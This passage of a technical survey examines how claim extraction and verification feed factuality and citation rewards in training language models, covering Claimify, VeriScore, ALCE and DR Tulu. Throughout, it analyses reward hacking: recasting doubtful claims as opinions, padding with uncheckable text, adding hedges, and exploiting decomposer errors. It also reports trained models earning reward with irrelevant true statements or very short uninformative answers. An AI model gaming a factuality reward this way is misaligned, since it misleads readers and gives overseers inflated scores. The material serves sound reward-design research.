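Other groups have also had trouble agreeing on which statements can be checked. Annotators for *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) agreed 73.7% of the time on whether a statement described checkable video content. The researchers kept every statement that at least one annotator had marked as checkable. Requiring both annotators to mark it would have made the list shorter, so T depends partly on how a designer settles such disagreements. *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking conversations, compared its annotators' labels with those of existing datasets. In 86.7% of the disagreements, the dataset had marked a turn as verifiable and VISTA's annotators considered it unverifiable.

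*VEX-Bench* (2026) has a model rate the checkability of a whole article from 1, for pure opinion, to 5, for text dense with separate factual assertions. A scale describes mixed text better than a yes-or-no label, but computing S/T still requires a yes-or-no decision about each statement.

Objective claims are not always easier to settle than subjective ones. In *Peerify*, the two models left 41.4% of the claims tagged as objective and 38.2% of those tagged as subjective for a person to settle. With 800 claims, that gap could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that removing subjective claims makes the remaining verdicts more reliable.

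### How Claimify decides what to extract

Claimify, which comes from Microsoft Research, makes these decisions in separate steps. It takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences and processes each one as follows:

1. **Selection.** A language model reads the sentence with up to five sentences on either side. It rejects the sentence, rewrites it to keep only the checkable part, or passes it on unchanged. The model does this three times, and the sentence goes forward if at least two attempts find something to check.
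2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words that could refer to several things and for grammar that allows several readings. If the question and the five preceding sentences would lead most readers to the same reading, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit.
3. **Refusal.** If readers would probably disagree, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. Disambiguation also runs three times, and a sentence needs two successes to survive.
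4. **Decomposition.** The model splits what is left into claims that make sense on their own.

The examples below are from Metropolitansky and Larson. Those about John Smith are invented cases from Claimify's prompts, and the others show how Claimify handled Copilot's answers.

| Outcome | Sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | A medical advance "could revolutionize transplantation" and other treatments. | No claim, because "could" signals speculation |
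| Trimmed | Logging, mining and other activities threaten some organisms, which may die out without conservation. | Only the present threat remains |
| Clarified | At the time, he led the company's operations and finance teams. | In 2010, John Smith led TurboCorp's operations and finance teams. |
| Refused | According to CNN, solar power is among the best climate solutions, and it could dominate the US grid 10 years from now. | No claim, because the starting year is unknown and the forecast may be CNN's or the writer's |
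| Split | In 2010, John Smith led TurboCorp's operations and finance teams. | Two claims, one for each team |

Claimify's most unusual feature is that it refuses to extract claims from sentences it can't disambiguate, but this affects only 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. With GPT-4o, Claimify refused 3.2% of sentences and found claims in 58%, so it must have rejected most of the others at selection. How the selection prompt treats speculation and interpretation therefore matters far more to a writer than how the next step treats ambiguity.

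The prompt also doesn't treat vagueness as ambiguity. It lets through a statement that someone was "involved in" the early days of a company because the phrase has one meaning, even though it commits the writer to little. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that Claimify may also extract "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which has no ambiguous phrase but can't be checked properly without knowing the period.

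### Opinions that the text reports

An opinion such as "The bridge is ugly" becomes a factual claim when the text attributes it to someone, as in "The mayor called the bridge ugly." Under a rule in the TriQua prompt by Liu and colleagues, the decomposer treats the existence of the opinion as the fact. If a text says that critics described a film as thrilling, the claim is that critics expressed a positive view, so the verifier looks for such reviews and doesn't judge the film. Reported findings and estimates work the same way, with the source as the subject of the triple, a verb like "estimates" as the relation and the estimate as the object.

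Claimify's prompt also instructs the model to keep attributions to a speaker. If a text says that John highlights the importance of transparent communication, the extracted claim must include John. If the text says that John's career underscores the importance of transparent communication, the model should extract nothing, because this is the writer's interpretation.

TriQua has another rule for facts inside opinions. From a sentence about "the innovative Company X" releasing a product, the decomposer should extract the release and leave out "innovative". If nothing factual remains, it should return an empty list. The prompt gives the example of a writer's opinion that a city plan will likely destroy local businesses. The correct output is an empty list, even though the prediction could be checked in a few years by counting the businesses.

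Checking a reported opinion as a report preserves the meaning of the text, but it also lets the writer avoid a difficult claim by attributing it to someone else. Suppose "The bridge is unsafe" has a 30% chance of being supported, and a local newspaper quotes a resident who says so. "A resident called the bridge unsafe" is then almost certain to pass. This change improves the text if readers learn whose view it is and can judge the source, but not if the writer simply cites whoever happens to have made the doubtful claim. S/T gives the same credit in both cases.

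### Four policies and what they reward

Suppose a report has T checkable claims, S of them supported, and u statements that the system classes as uncheckable. If each uncheckable statement earns a credit of w, the score is

score = (S + w × u) / (T + u)

Let w be the credit given to each uncheckable statement, S the number of supported claims, and T the number of checkable claims. Counting uncheckable statements as unsupported sets w to 0, and giving them full credit sets it to 1. A separate label can have any weight in between. Dropping them gives a score of S/T, the report's precision, which is the same as setting w to S/T. Adding uncheckable statements therefore raises the score if w is higher than S/T and lowers it if w is lower.

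Suppose a report has ten checkable claims, eight of them supported, plus five sentences of analysis that the system classes as uncheckable. The writer could add one more factual claim, which has a probability q of being supported, or recast that claim as an opinion.

If uncheckable statements **count as unsupported**, the five sentences lower the score from 80% to 53% (8/15), and deleting them restores it. Rewording a doubtful claim as an opinion never helps, because the opinion is certain to be marked unsupported. This policy stops a model from raising its score with uncheckable statements, but it also penalizes every judgment, recommendation and transition, including those that readers asked for.

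**Dropping uncheckable statements before scoring** keeps the score at 80%, so the writer isn't penalized for including the analysis. But the writer can also avoid a penalty by recasting the doubtful claim as an opinion. Stating it plainly lowers the expected score if q, the chance that it is supported, is below the report's current precision. If q is 50%, the expected score is 77% with the plain claim and 80% with the opinion. Deleting the claim also gives 80%, but an opinion lets the writer keep suggesting the same thing to the reader.

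One option is to **give statements that cannot be checked a separate label with its own weight**, w. With w = 0.5, the five sentences lower this report's score to 70%, but they would raise the score of a report with three supported claims out of ten from 30% to 37%. The policy discourages analysis in accurate reports and rewards padding in inaccurate ones. It also rewards recasting whenever q is below w. *VISTA* labels subjective statements and abstentions separately from unsupported ones, which helps people reading the results, but only the weight affects a writer in training.

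If statements that cannot be checked get full credit, the analysis raises the score to 87% (13/15), and adding more analysis would bring it closer to 100%. Rewording a checkable claim so that it cannot be checked can never lower the expected score, because the original claim could earn at most full credit.

The effect can be large, as in the invented report on the Arvik bridge, which contains two supported claims, a wrong cost, an unsupported comparison with other crossings and an opinion. Suppose the writer replaces the cost with "The bridge was far from cheap" and the comparison with "It is arguably the county's finest crossing", and the system classifies both as opinions.

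| Policy | Original report | Two claims recast as opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Count as unsupported | 2/5 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Drop before scoring | 2/4 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Separate label, half credit | 2.5/5 = 50% | 3.5/5 = 70% |
| Full credit | 3/5 = 60% | 5/5 = 100% |

The second version has no errors, but it also no longer tells the reader what the bridge cost.

When a system drops opinions from scoring, a recall term reduces the incentive to recast a doubtful claim as an opinion. With F1@K and K = 10, stating the claim that has a 50% chance of being supported in the ten-claim report gives an expected score of 0.81, and recasting it gives 0.80. Once the report has K supported claims, the recall term no longer discourages recasting. If a text contains only opinions, dropping them leaves a precision of 0/0, so the designer has to choose a score. F1@K gives such a text zero.

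Most systems count checkable claims with no evidence as unsupported. Dropping these claims would not penalize a model for inventing details too obscure for any search to find, and giving them full credit would reward it for doing so.

### What training runs have shown

These effects follow from the formulas, but a model may not discover them in training. The closest test of the full-credit policy is an experiment in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Chen and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that the retrieved documents did not contradict, so claims with no evidence received full credit. They reasoned that a failed search would then affect all answers equally instead of adding noise. The model learned to exploit the reward by making true statements that were less relevant to the prompt, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell. Chen and colleagues don't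 report a rise in opinions or in claims too obscure to check.

Chen and colleagues' main reward, which depends on whether the documents contradict anything in the answer, also gives full marks for admitting uncertainty. On short factual questions from PopQA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3% before training. Credit for admitting uncertainty was useful here because the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model helped prevent it from exploiting the reward. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty, the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative answers.

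*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, deals with vague wording directly. Its prompt for the judge model calls hedging a common form of reward hacking, meaning a way to raise the score without doing the task better. The judge counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly settles the matter. A further penalty applies to phrases like "possibly" and "A or B":

new reward = reward × exp(−c × max(0, n − f))

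Here n is the number of such phrases, f is the number allowed without penalty, which depends on the caption's length, and c sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 0.1, for example, three phrases over the allowance would cut the reward by 26%. If the judge finds nothing to compare between a caption and its reference, the caption gets a neutral reward, because a full reward would favor short and noncommittal captions.

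The paper's main results measure errors, omissions and length, but not the number of hedges, so they don't show how much vague wording the penalty prevented. The penalty would also be harder to justify for research reports. It is based on the number of hedging phrases, regardless of whether the doubt is reasonable, though a judge can check that by looking at the image. A careful report on a disputed question may need more hedges than the allowance permits.

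### Scoring a hedged claim

Linguists treat a hedge as a sign of how strongly a speaker is committed to a statement, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) explains, but the hedges that language models write often don't match their internal confidence. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) counts "may", "I believe" and "if ... then" as hedges, and *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) includes "often", "approximately" and "up to". A filter that removed every hedged sentence would therefore lose a statement about a grant of "up to" 4,000 shekels, even though that statement is easy to check.

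A decomposer can handle "The cables may be corroding" in three ways. If it drops the sentence, as Claimify's rule on "could" suggests, the writer isn't penalized for the hedged statement. If it removes the "may", the claim becomes too strong. It can also keep the "may", as in TriQua's prompt, where words like "can" and "may" stay in the relation. This preserves the meaning but leaves the verifier to decide how much evidence a possibility needs. A lenient verifier would accept almost any possibility, so the writer could raise factual precision by adding "may" to every doubtful claim.

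None of these treatments tests whether the degree of doubt is right. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for expressions of uncertainty in long answers, notes that the long-form factuality studies it reviews, including those behind FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, did not examine this. A standard way to score stated probabilities is the Brier rule. If a hedge expresses a confidence c, and y is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, the claim earns

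1 − (c − y)²

The expected score is highest when c equals the real chance of support, so the writer gains nothing by sounding more or less certain than the evidence warrants. But c is hard to infer from ordinary prose. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the confidence expressed by "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", and their ratings ranged from 45 to 65 out of 100. If the date is right, the sentence would score between 0.70 and 0.88, depending on whose rating is used as c.

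Averaging such scores over a report would also bring back the padding problem. A claim stated with 50% confidence scores 0.75 whether or not the evidence supports it, so a writer whose other claims average below 0.75 could raise the report's score by adding guesses at 50%.

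## Mistakes decomposers make and how they are measured

Any scheme for scoring claims assumes that the listed claims are the ones the writer made, but decomposers often break this assumption. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) read cases in which a verifier judged a text correctly as a whole but incorrectly after it was split, and sorted the decomposers' mistakes into omission, ambiguity, over-splitting and altered meaning. A reward designer needs a more detailed list of mistakes, because omitting a claim changes S and T differently from only removing its context.

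### What each mistake does to the score

If a report makes ten claims and eight are supported, its factual precision is 80%. The table shows how a single decomposer mistake can raise or lower that score.

| Mistake | When it helps the writer | When it hurts the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Drops an unsupported claim: 8/9 = 89% | Drops a supported claim: 7/9 = 78% |
| Invention | Adds a supported claim: 9/11 = 82% | Adds an unsupported claim: 8/11 = 73% |
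| Changed meaning, lost context or unresolved ambiguity | An unsupported claim passes: 9/10 = 90% | A supported claim fails: 7/10 = 70% |
| Repetition | Repeats a supported claim: 9/11 = 82% | Repeats an unsupported claim: 8/11 = 73% |
| Over-splitting | Turns one supported claim into three: 10/12 = 83% | Turns one unsupported claim into three: 8/12 = 67% |
| Under-splitting | Joins a supported and an unsupported claim, and the pair passes: 8/9 = 89% | The pair fails: 7/9 = 78% |

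An accurate writer's precision rises most when the decomposer drops an unsupported claim. For a report with only two supported claims out of ten, adding an easy supported claim helps more, raising precision from 20% to 27% (3/11), while dropping an unsupported claim raises it to 22% (2/9). F1@K penalizes the omission of supported claims more than precision does. With K = 10, dropping one supported claim from a report with eight supported claims out of ten lowers F1@K from 0.80 to 0.74, but lowers precision by only two points.

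A decomposer can omit the one claim that needed checking. Hu and colleagues' data includes a sentence claiming that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID. The decomposer returned three claims: other countries have proved something, the regulator withdrew approval, and hydroxychloroquine was considered a COVID drug. All three would probably pass, so a writer whose main claim is unsupported could score 3/3. In another example, the decomposer kept the number of Pakistanis France had supposedly deported but dropped the stated reason, so nobody would check it.

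Metropolitansky and Larson found that the details decomposers invented mostly came from outside knowledge or faulty inference. One answer said that some critics disliked the Eiffel Tower, and the decomposer described them as "present at the 1889 World's Fair". The writer never said that, but would lose credit if no source confirmed it.

In the clearest case of changed meaning, a text credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, but the decomposer produced four claims saying that neither man founded either institution. This corrected the writer's error, so the score could rise from 0/4 to 4/4.

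A claim can become ambiguous when it is taken out of context. "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", taken from a sentence about tuberculosis, may match a page about the wrong species or no page at all. A decomposer can also resolve a reference wrongly. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, "these technologies" meant digital health tools, but the decomposer replaced the phrase with eight kinds of medical technology from the whole answer.

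Over-splitting produces filler such as "I am an AI language model" and can turn a true statement into false claims. North America, Europe and Asia together surround the Arctic Ocean, but one decomposer claimed separately that each continent's land surrounds it. A strict verifier would reject all three claims, lowering the ten-claim report's score from 8/10 to 7/12. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports the opposite mistake in its error analysis, where the verifier accepted unsplit statements after finding evidence for only part of them.

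People and models usually extract the same number of claims from a sentence. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators differed on 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT extracted more claims in 48 of these and fewer in 18.

### When splitting helps a verifier

Hu and colleagues tested how splitting affects the verdict on a whole text. They used 382 claims from Wikipedia (WiCE), 400 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (ClaimDecomp), 184 ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions (FELM) and 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. GPT-4o mini split each text with the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore.

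Three verifiers (AlignScore, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and GPT-4o mini) then scored each claim against Wikipedia or Google results. A text passed if the harmonic mean of its claims' scores was above 0.5. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing would score 50%.

| Texts and verifier | Not split | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE's prompt | FActScore's prompt |
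|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp, AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp, MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp, GPT-4o mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM, AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM, GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
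| Copilot, AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| Copilot, MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Copilot, GPT-4o mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting helped AlignScore, the weakest verifier, in 11 of 12 comparisons. It helped MiniCheck in only 3 of 12 and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 9. FActScore's prompt, which splits most finely, hurt both stronger verifiers on every dataset. Many of the differences are only a point or two, measured on a few hundred texts, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

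The paper also reports that splitting answers with WiCE's prompt raised MiniCheck's F1 on the ChatGPT answers from 48 to 68. Most of the gain came from MiniCheck accepting more answers overall. It accepted 79% of the supported answers after splitting, up from 38%, but the share of accepted answers that were supported fell slightly. Balanced accuracy rose by only two points.

How a system combines verdicts can matter as much as the verdicts themselves. FActScore's prompt produced about 58 claims per Copilot answer. On those lists, MiniCheck accepted 87% of the supported answers and GPT-4o mini only 17%, probably because GPT-4o mini gives more extreme scores. With 58 claims, one score of 0.01 pulls an otherwise perfect harmonic mean down to 0.37. Under S/T, one rejected claim would lower the score by less than two percentage points.

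Two other papers support parts of this account. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker, found that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialized checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, splitting brought no gain on two datasets when every small claim got the same evidence as the original claim, which fits the paper's hypothesis about matching evidence.

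### Easier claims against added noise

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let A be the verifier's accuracy with clean input, which is usually higher for a short claim than for a whole text. Let e be the chance that a bad search spoils the verdict on the whole text, and E the combined chance that a decomposition error or any of the claim searches spoils it. Then

accuracy without splitting = A(whole text) × (1 − e)

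accuracy with splitting = A(short claim) × (1 − E)

Suppose e is 5% and E is 20%. If a weak verifier is 60% accurate on whole texts and 85% accurate on short claims, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68% after accounting for e and E. If a strong verifier is 85% accurate on whole texts and 92% accurate on short claims, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 81% to 74%. These numbers are invented, because Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E.

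Hu and colleagues tested the trade-off indirectly. They joined up to nine human-labeled claims from the Copilot answers into one text and told GPT-4o to split it into a specified number of claims. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. They suggest keeping the number of claims below the number of sentences in complex texts, but this advice is for giving a text a single verdict, not for a reward that gives partial credit.

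A second test, which added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia claim, was less convincing. Without splitting, MiniCheck's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 55.5% on these longer texts, and splitting them raised it by at most one point. The longer texts kept the original claims' labels, although nobody had checked the added sentences.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o label the errors in each prompt's claim lists, and its labels agreed with people's on 83% of 100 samples. FActScore's prompt over-split more often, while VeriScore's left out more context. Asking a model to find and repair these errors raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy with FActScore's prompt from 57.9% to 67.0% on the ChatGPT answers. Accuracy without any splitting was 65.3%. The repair prompt allowed the model to leave a text whole, so part of the repair may have been undoing the splitting.

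### Testing the claim list directly

A final verdict can be right even if the claim list is poor. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore evaluate the list itself, with three tests:

- **Entailment:** if the source text is true, the claim must be true. This catches invention and changed meaning.
- **Coverage:** the claims should include the checkable information in each sentence and leave out the rest.
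- **Decontextualization:** restoring missing context should not change the verdict.

They leave out atomicity because splitting has no natural end point.

To measure coverage, GPT-4o divides each sentence into pieces of information, called elements, and labels each one as checkable or not. It then decides whether the extracted claims contain each element. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two checkable elements, the number of stars and the number of stripes, and one opinion, that the flag is iconic. A method that extracts "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" finds claims in the right sentence but gets all three elements wrong, because it includes the opinion and omits both numbers.

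To check for missing context, the system compares each claim with the fuller version described earlier. A result counts as good if the claim already has all its context, if both versions fail, or if the short claim's evidence supports both versions, even when the search for the fuller version finds no support.

The main comparison ran every method with GPT-4o on the same Copilot answers. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for checkable and uncheckable elements.

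| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable elements included | Uncheckable elements left out | Coverage (macro-F1) | Good context results (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 83.7 | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 62.5 | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 57.3 | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 56.2 | 78.4% |

VeriScore left out 44% of the checkable elements. SAFE and DnD included most of the checkable elements but also about three quarters or more of the uncheckable ones. About one in nine of DnD's claims didn't follow from the text, so the writer would be scored partly on statements it never made. The methods differed little in how well their claims preserved context. With Bing as the search engine, Claimify's lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant.

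Two other methods, AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT, only decide whether a sentence contains a checkable claim. They agreed with the human labels on 81.6% and 81.5% of sentences, respectively, compared with 91.8% for Claimify, 79.0% for VeriScore, 65.0% for SAFE and 63.7% for DnD.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested their own method, Claimify, and several of their choices favored it. One author both helped label the sentences and settled every disagreement in the main round. The annotators' guidelines and Claimify's prompt share many examples, including "Technological progress should be inclusive", so the coverage test partly measures agreement with Claimify's definition of a checkable claim. The test also excluded sentences that Claimify had rejected as ambiguous, so these didn't count as omissions.

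Claimify's large lead over VeriScore also depends on the model. With Mistral Large, Claimify scored 74.9 on coverage and VeriScore scored 74.8. With DeepSeek-V3, they scored 76.7 and 76.6. Claimify still led SAFE and DnD by about 20 points or more. Most of this lead comes from the selection step, since Claimify's coverage score with GPT-4o fell from 83.7 to 54.4 without it.

The automatic judge, GPT-4o, made few mistakes, but nearly all of them overstated coverage. Metropolitansky and Larson manually checked 806 coverage labels and disagreed with 25. In 24 of those, GPT-4o had credited a method with an element that the method had missed. For example, six short claims about gene therapy mentioned genetic diseases, corrected genes and affected cells, and GPT-4o gave credit for the connection between them even though none of the claims stated it.

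### Training and choosing a decomposer

A developer can also use quality tests as a reward for the decomposer itself. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, trained small models of 80 to 780 million parameters with a reward that adds up three scores:

- **Completeness:** the probability, according to an entailment model, that the claims together support the original text.
- **Correctness:** the share of claims that the original text supports.
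- **Semantic entropy:** −Σ P(C) log P(C), where each cluster C groups claims that overlap in meaning and P(C) is its share of all claims. Unlike DecompScore, this gives no credit for paraphrases.

The largest model had a completeness of 93.7% and a correctness of 98.9% after learning from example decompositions alone. Reinforcement learning with the reward left both almost unchanged and raised entropy from 0.25 to 0.28. All seven fact-checking systems tested were 0.1 to 6.6 points less accurate with the new model's claims than with unsplit text. Huang attributes this to a rule that rejected the whole text if any claim failed.

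The reward can also favor incomplete and incorrect output, because completeness and correctness can't exceed 1 each, while entropy grows with the number of distinct claims and reaches 2.3 for ten unrelated ones. An untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a completeness of only 24% and a correctness of 11%, but an entropy of 2.62. With the default equal weights, its published averages add up to 2.97, compared with 2.21 for the best trained model. Huang's models did not drift toward such output, even though the formula would have rewarded it.

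Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues compared five extractors for Peerify in September 2026, using claims from peer reviews. GPT-5-mini judged whether each extracted claim matched one in a reference list. Precision here is the share of extracted claims with a match, and recall is the share of reference claims the extractor found.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenice | 0.872 | 0.538 | 0.665 |
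| Qwen3-4B | 0.889 | 0.587 | 0.707 |
| Gemma | 0.868 | 0.762 | 0.811 |
| o4-mini | 0.990 | 0.817 | 0.895 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.994 | 0.849 | 0.915 |

Compared with Qwen3-4B, o4-mini scored 23 points higher on recall and 10 points higher on precision, with the share of unmatched claims falling from 11% to 1%. The paper names o4-mini as the source of the reference list in one place and GPT-5-mini in another, so one of the two top scores is probably inflated because that model was graded against its own list.

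Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B anyway. It costs nothing per call, while the API models cost $0.11 to $0.29 per review, and they argue that a missed claim only reduces coverage while a badly formed one corrupts a test item. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a reward, the writer can get any missed claim wrong without penalty. Even random misses make the score less stable. Suppose a report has 40 claims, 32 of them supported, and the decomposer finds a different random subset on each run. The score's standard deviation would be about 5 points at Qwen3-4B's recall and 3 at o4-mini's.

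### Random differences between runs

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same text can produce different claim lists. Amatya and colleagues found this in more than half of their repeated VeriScore runs. Always taking the most likely word, as Hu and colleagues did, can reduce this variation, but the list still depends on the model. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama-3.1-8B, the number of claims per Copilot answer rose from 57.6 to 72.6 with FActScore's prompt and fell from 18.3 to 11.6 with WiCE's.

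How much this matters depends on how far the answers really differ. A developer can find out by scoring every answer in a group several times and comparing two variances:

signal-to-noise ratio = variance between the answers' true average scores / variance between repeated scores of one answer

The averages of a few runs still contain some noise, so with m runs per answer, the developer estimates the numerator as the variance of the observed averages minus 1/m of the noise variance.

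If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the ratio determines how often a single scoring run ranks two answers in the wrong order:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 4 | 15% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 1/4 | 35% |

If the true scores in a group have a standard deviation of 3 points, the noise in o4-mini's recall in the example above would put a quarter of pairs in the wrong order, and the noise in Qwen3-4B's recall would misorder about a third. Averaging four independent runs cuts the noise variance to a quarter but takes four times as much compute.

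Ranking answers within a GRPO group is harder than ranking unrelated texts. VeriScore's close match with human scores was measured on biographies of different people, some much more accurate than others. The answers in a GRPO group all come from one policy and one prompt, so they often differ little in quality. If they are all equally good, their advantages reflect only scoring noise.

This kind of noise also affects training on long reports. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on whole research tasks, with rewards meant to encourage accurate citation. Longer claim lists average out some extraction noise, but scoring each report several times to reduce it further takes a lot of compute.

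### Systematic errors that a writer can learn

Random extraction errors slow learning, but they mostly cancel over many prompts, so more samples make up for them. Systematic errors, as with the differently worded Arvik reports, add up, and the policy learns them more thoroughly with more samples.

The errors that Hu and colleagues found are partly systematic. A reward that uses FActScore's prompt would favor sentences that break into many easy claims. One that uses VeriScore's prompt would favor putting doubtful statements in forms that the extractor tends to leave out. These are predictions from measurements on finished texts, and a policy might not learn either strategy.

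Repeated scoring can't reveal a systematic error, because the same mistake occurs in every run. A developer can look for one by rewriting a text in several ways without changing its facts, scoring each version many times, and comparing the averages. Any difference between the averages comes from the wording.

Voting reduces random error but can strengthen a bias. In Claimify's two-out-of-three vote, if each attempt independently keeps a sentence with probability p, the vote keeps it with probability 3p² − 2p³. The vote therefore keeps a sentence 97% of the time if a single attempt keeps it 90% of the time, which makes the claim list more stable. But if a single attempt keeps a sentence only 20% of the time, the vote keeps it about 10% of the time, so a writer who learned that wording would avoid the check about 90% of the time instead of 80%.

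## Matching claims to citations in attribution rewards

A decomposer's biases distort any claim-based reward, but attribution rewards have the further problem of matching claims to citations. They count only the sources that a report cites, so after splitting the text, the system has to decide which of those sources to judge each claim against. The text often doesn't make this clear. A citation at the end of a sentence may support the whole sentence or only its last clause, and a citation at the end of a paragraph may support everything in it or a single figure. Designers choose a boundary, such as a sentence or paragraph, and credit each claim only with the citations inside it. The writer decides where sentences and paragraphs end, so it has some control over which citations count for which claims.

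### Whole sentences in ALCE

Early automatic scoring treated each sentence of an answer as one claim. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that pairs each sentence with the citations in it. Each citation points to a 100-word passage, because people can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page. An entailment model then checks whether the sentence follows from the cited passages.

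A sentence has a citation recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages, joined together, support all of it, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences, so an uncited sentence such as "I'm happy to help" lowers the score. Gao and colleagues accepted this because almost every sentence in the answers they saw gave information that needed a source. That is less true of a research report with its own analysis and transitions.

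Citation precision is an average over citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if both of these hold:

1. The citation alone does not support the sentence.
2. The sentence's other citations still support it without this one.

The rule allows several sources for the same point, since people often cite more than one to add credibility. But it doesn't account for partial support, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a sentence gives a bridge's opening year and its cost. One source confirms only the year, and another confirms both. The first source doesn't fully support the sentence alone, and the second does so without the first, so the rule counts the first as irrelevant even though it supports half the sentence.

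Gao and colleagues also tested answers that copied either the top search result or only its first two sentences, and cited that result. Both kinds of answer got almost perfect citation scores, so a reward based on citations alone would not have penalized them. ALCE detected the full copy with a separate fluency score and the short copy with a correctness score.

They also used citation recall to choose among answers, which is a mild form of optimizing for it. ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question in a set of ambiguous factual questions, and the system kept the one with the highest recall. Average recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8 and precision from 72.5 to 81.6, while correctness barely changed (40.4 before, 40.2 after). Human evaluators also found that this selection improved the citations.

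### Claims marked by the writer

ALCE gives the Arvik report 0/3 even if its first two sentences cite the right source, because each of them contains one unsupported detail. Attaching citations to parts of sentences would let the writer show which words a source is meant to support. In *DR Tulu* (2026, first released in November 2025), Shao, Asai and colleagues trained an open research agent with 8 billion parameters to do this. It is instructed to put the exact words of each factual claim inside a tag that lists the identifiers of the supporting search results, and to leave filler untagged.

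*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) adapts the same citation reward and uses tags to define claims. Text inside a tag is a cited claim, and text outside the tags is an uncited claim. The writer splits the output into claims by tagging it, so no model has to extract them.

In both systems, a judge model gives each cited claim a recall of 1 if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 if it partially supports it and 0 if it doesn't support it. The judge also decides whether the cited text is relevant to the claim, which gives a precision of 1 or 0. For an uncited claim, the judge decides whether it needs a citation. If so, its recall is 0, and if not, its recall is 1. Its precision is 1 in either case, because it cites nothing irrelevant. The claim's score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which has only three possible values here:

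| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited and fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited and partially supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, relevant source, no support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cited, irrelevant source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The relevance verdict rarely changes the score, because a source that supports a claim is almost certainly relevant to it, and an unsupported claim scores 0 either way. The judge also reads all of a claim's sources together, so it may miss a useless citation next to a good one. ALCE tests each citation separately, so it would catch the useless one.

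Both systems then combine the average F1 with a format score:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format

In DR Tulu, the format score is the share of cited identifiers that match something the agent retrieved. A report full of invented identifiers scores 0 here, and so does a report with no citations. DeepRubric uses a longer formula:

format = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

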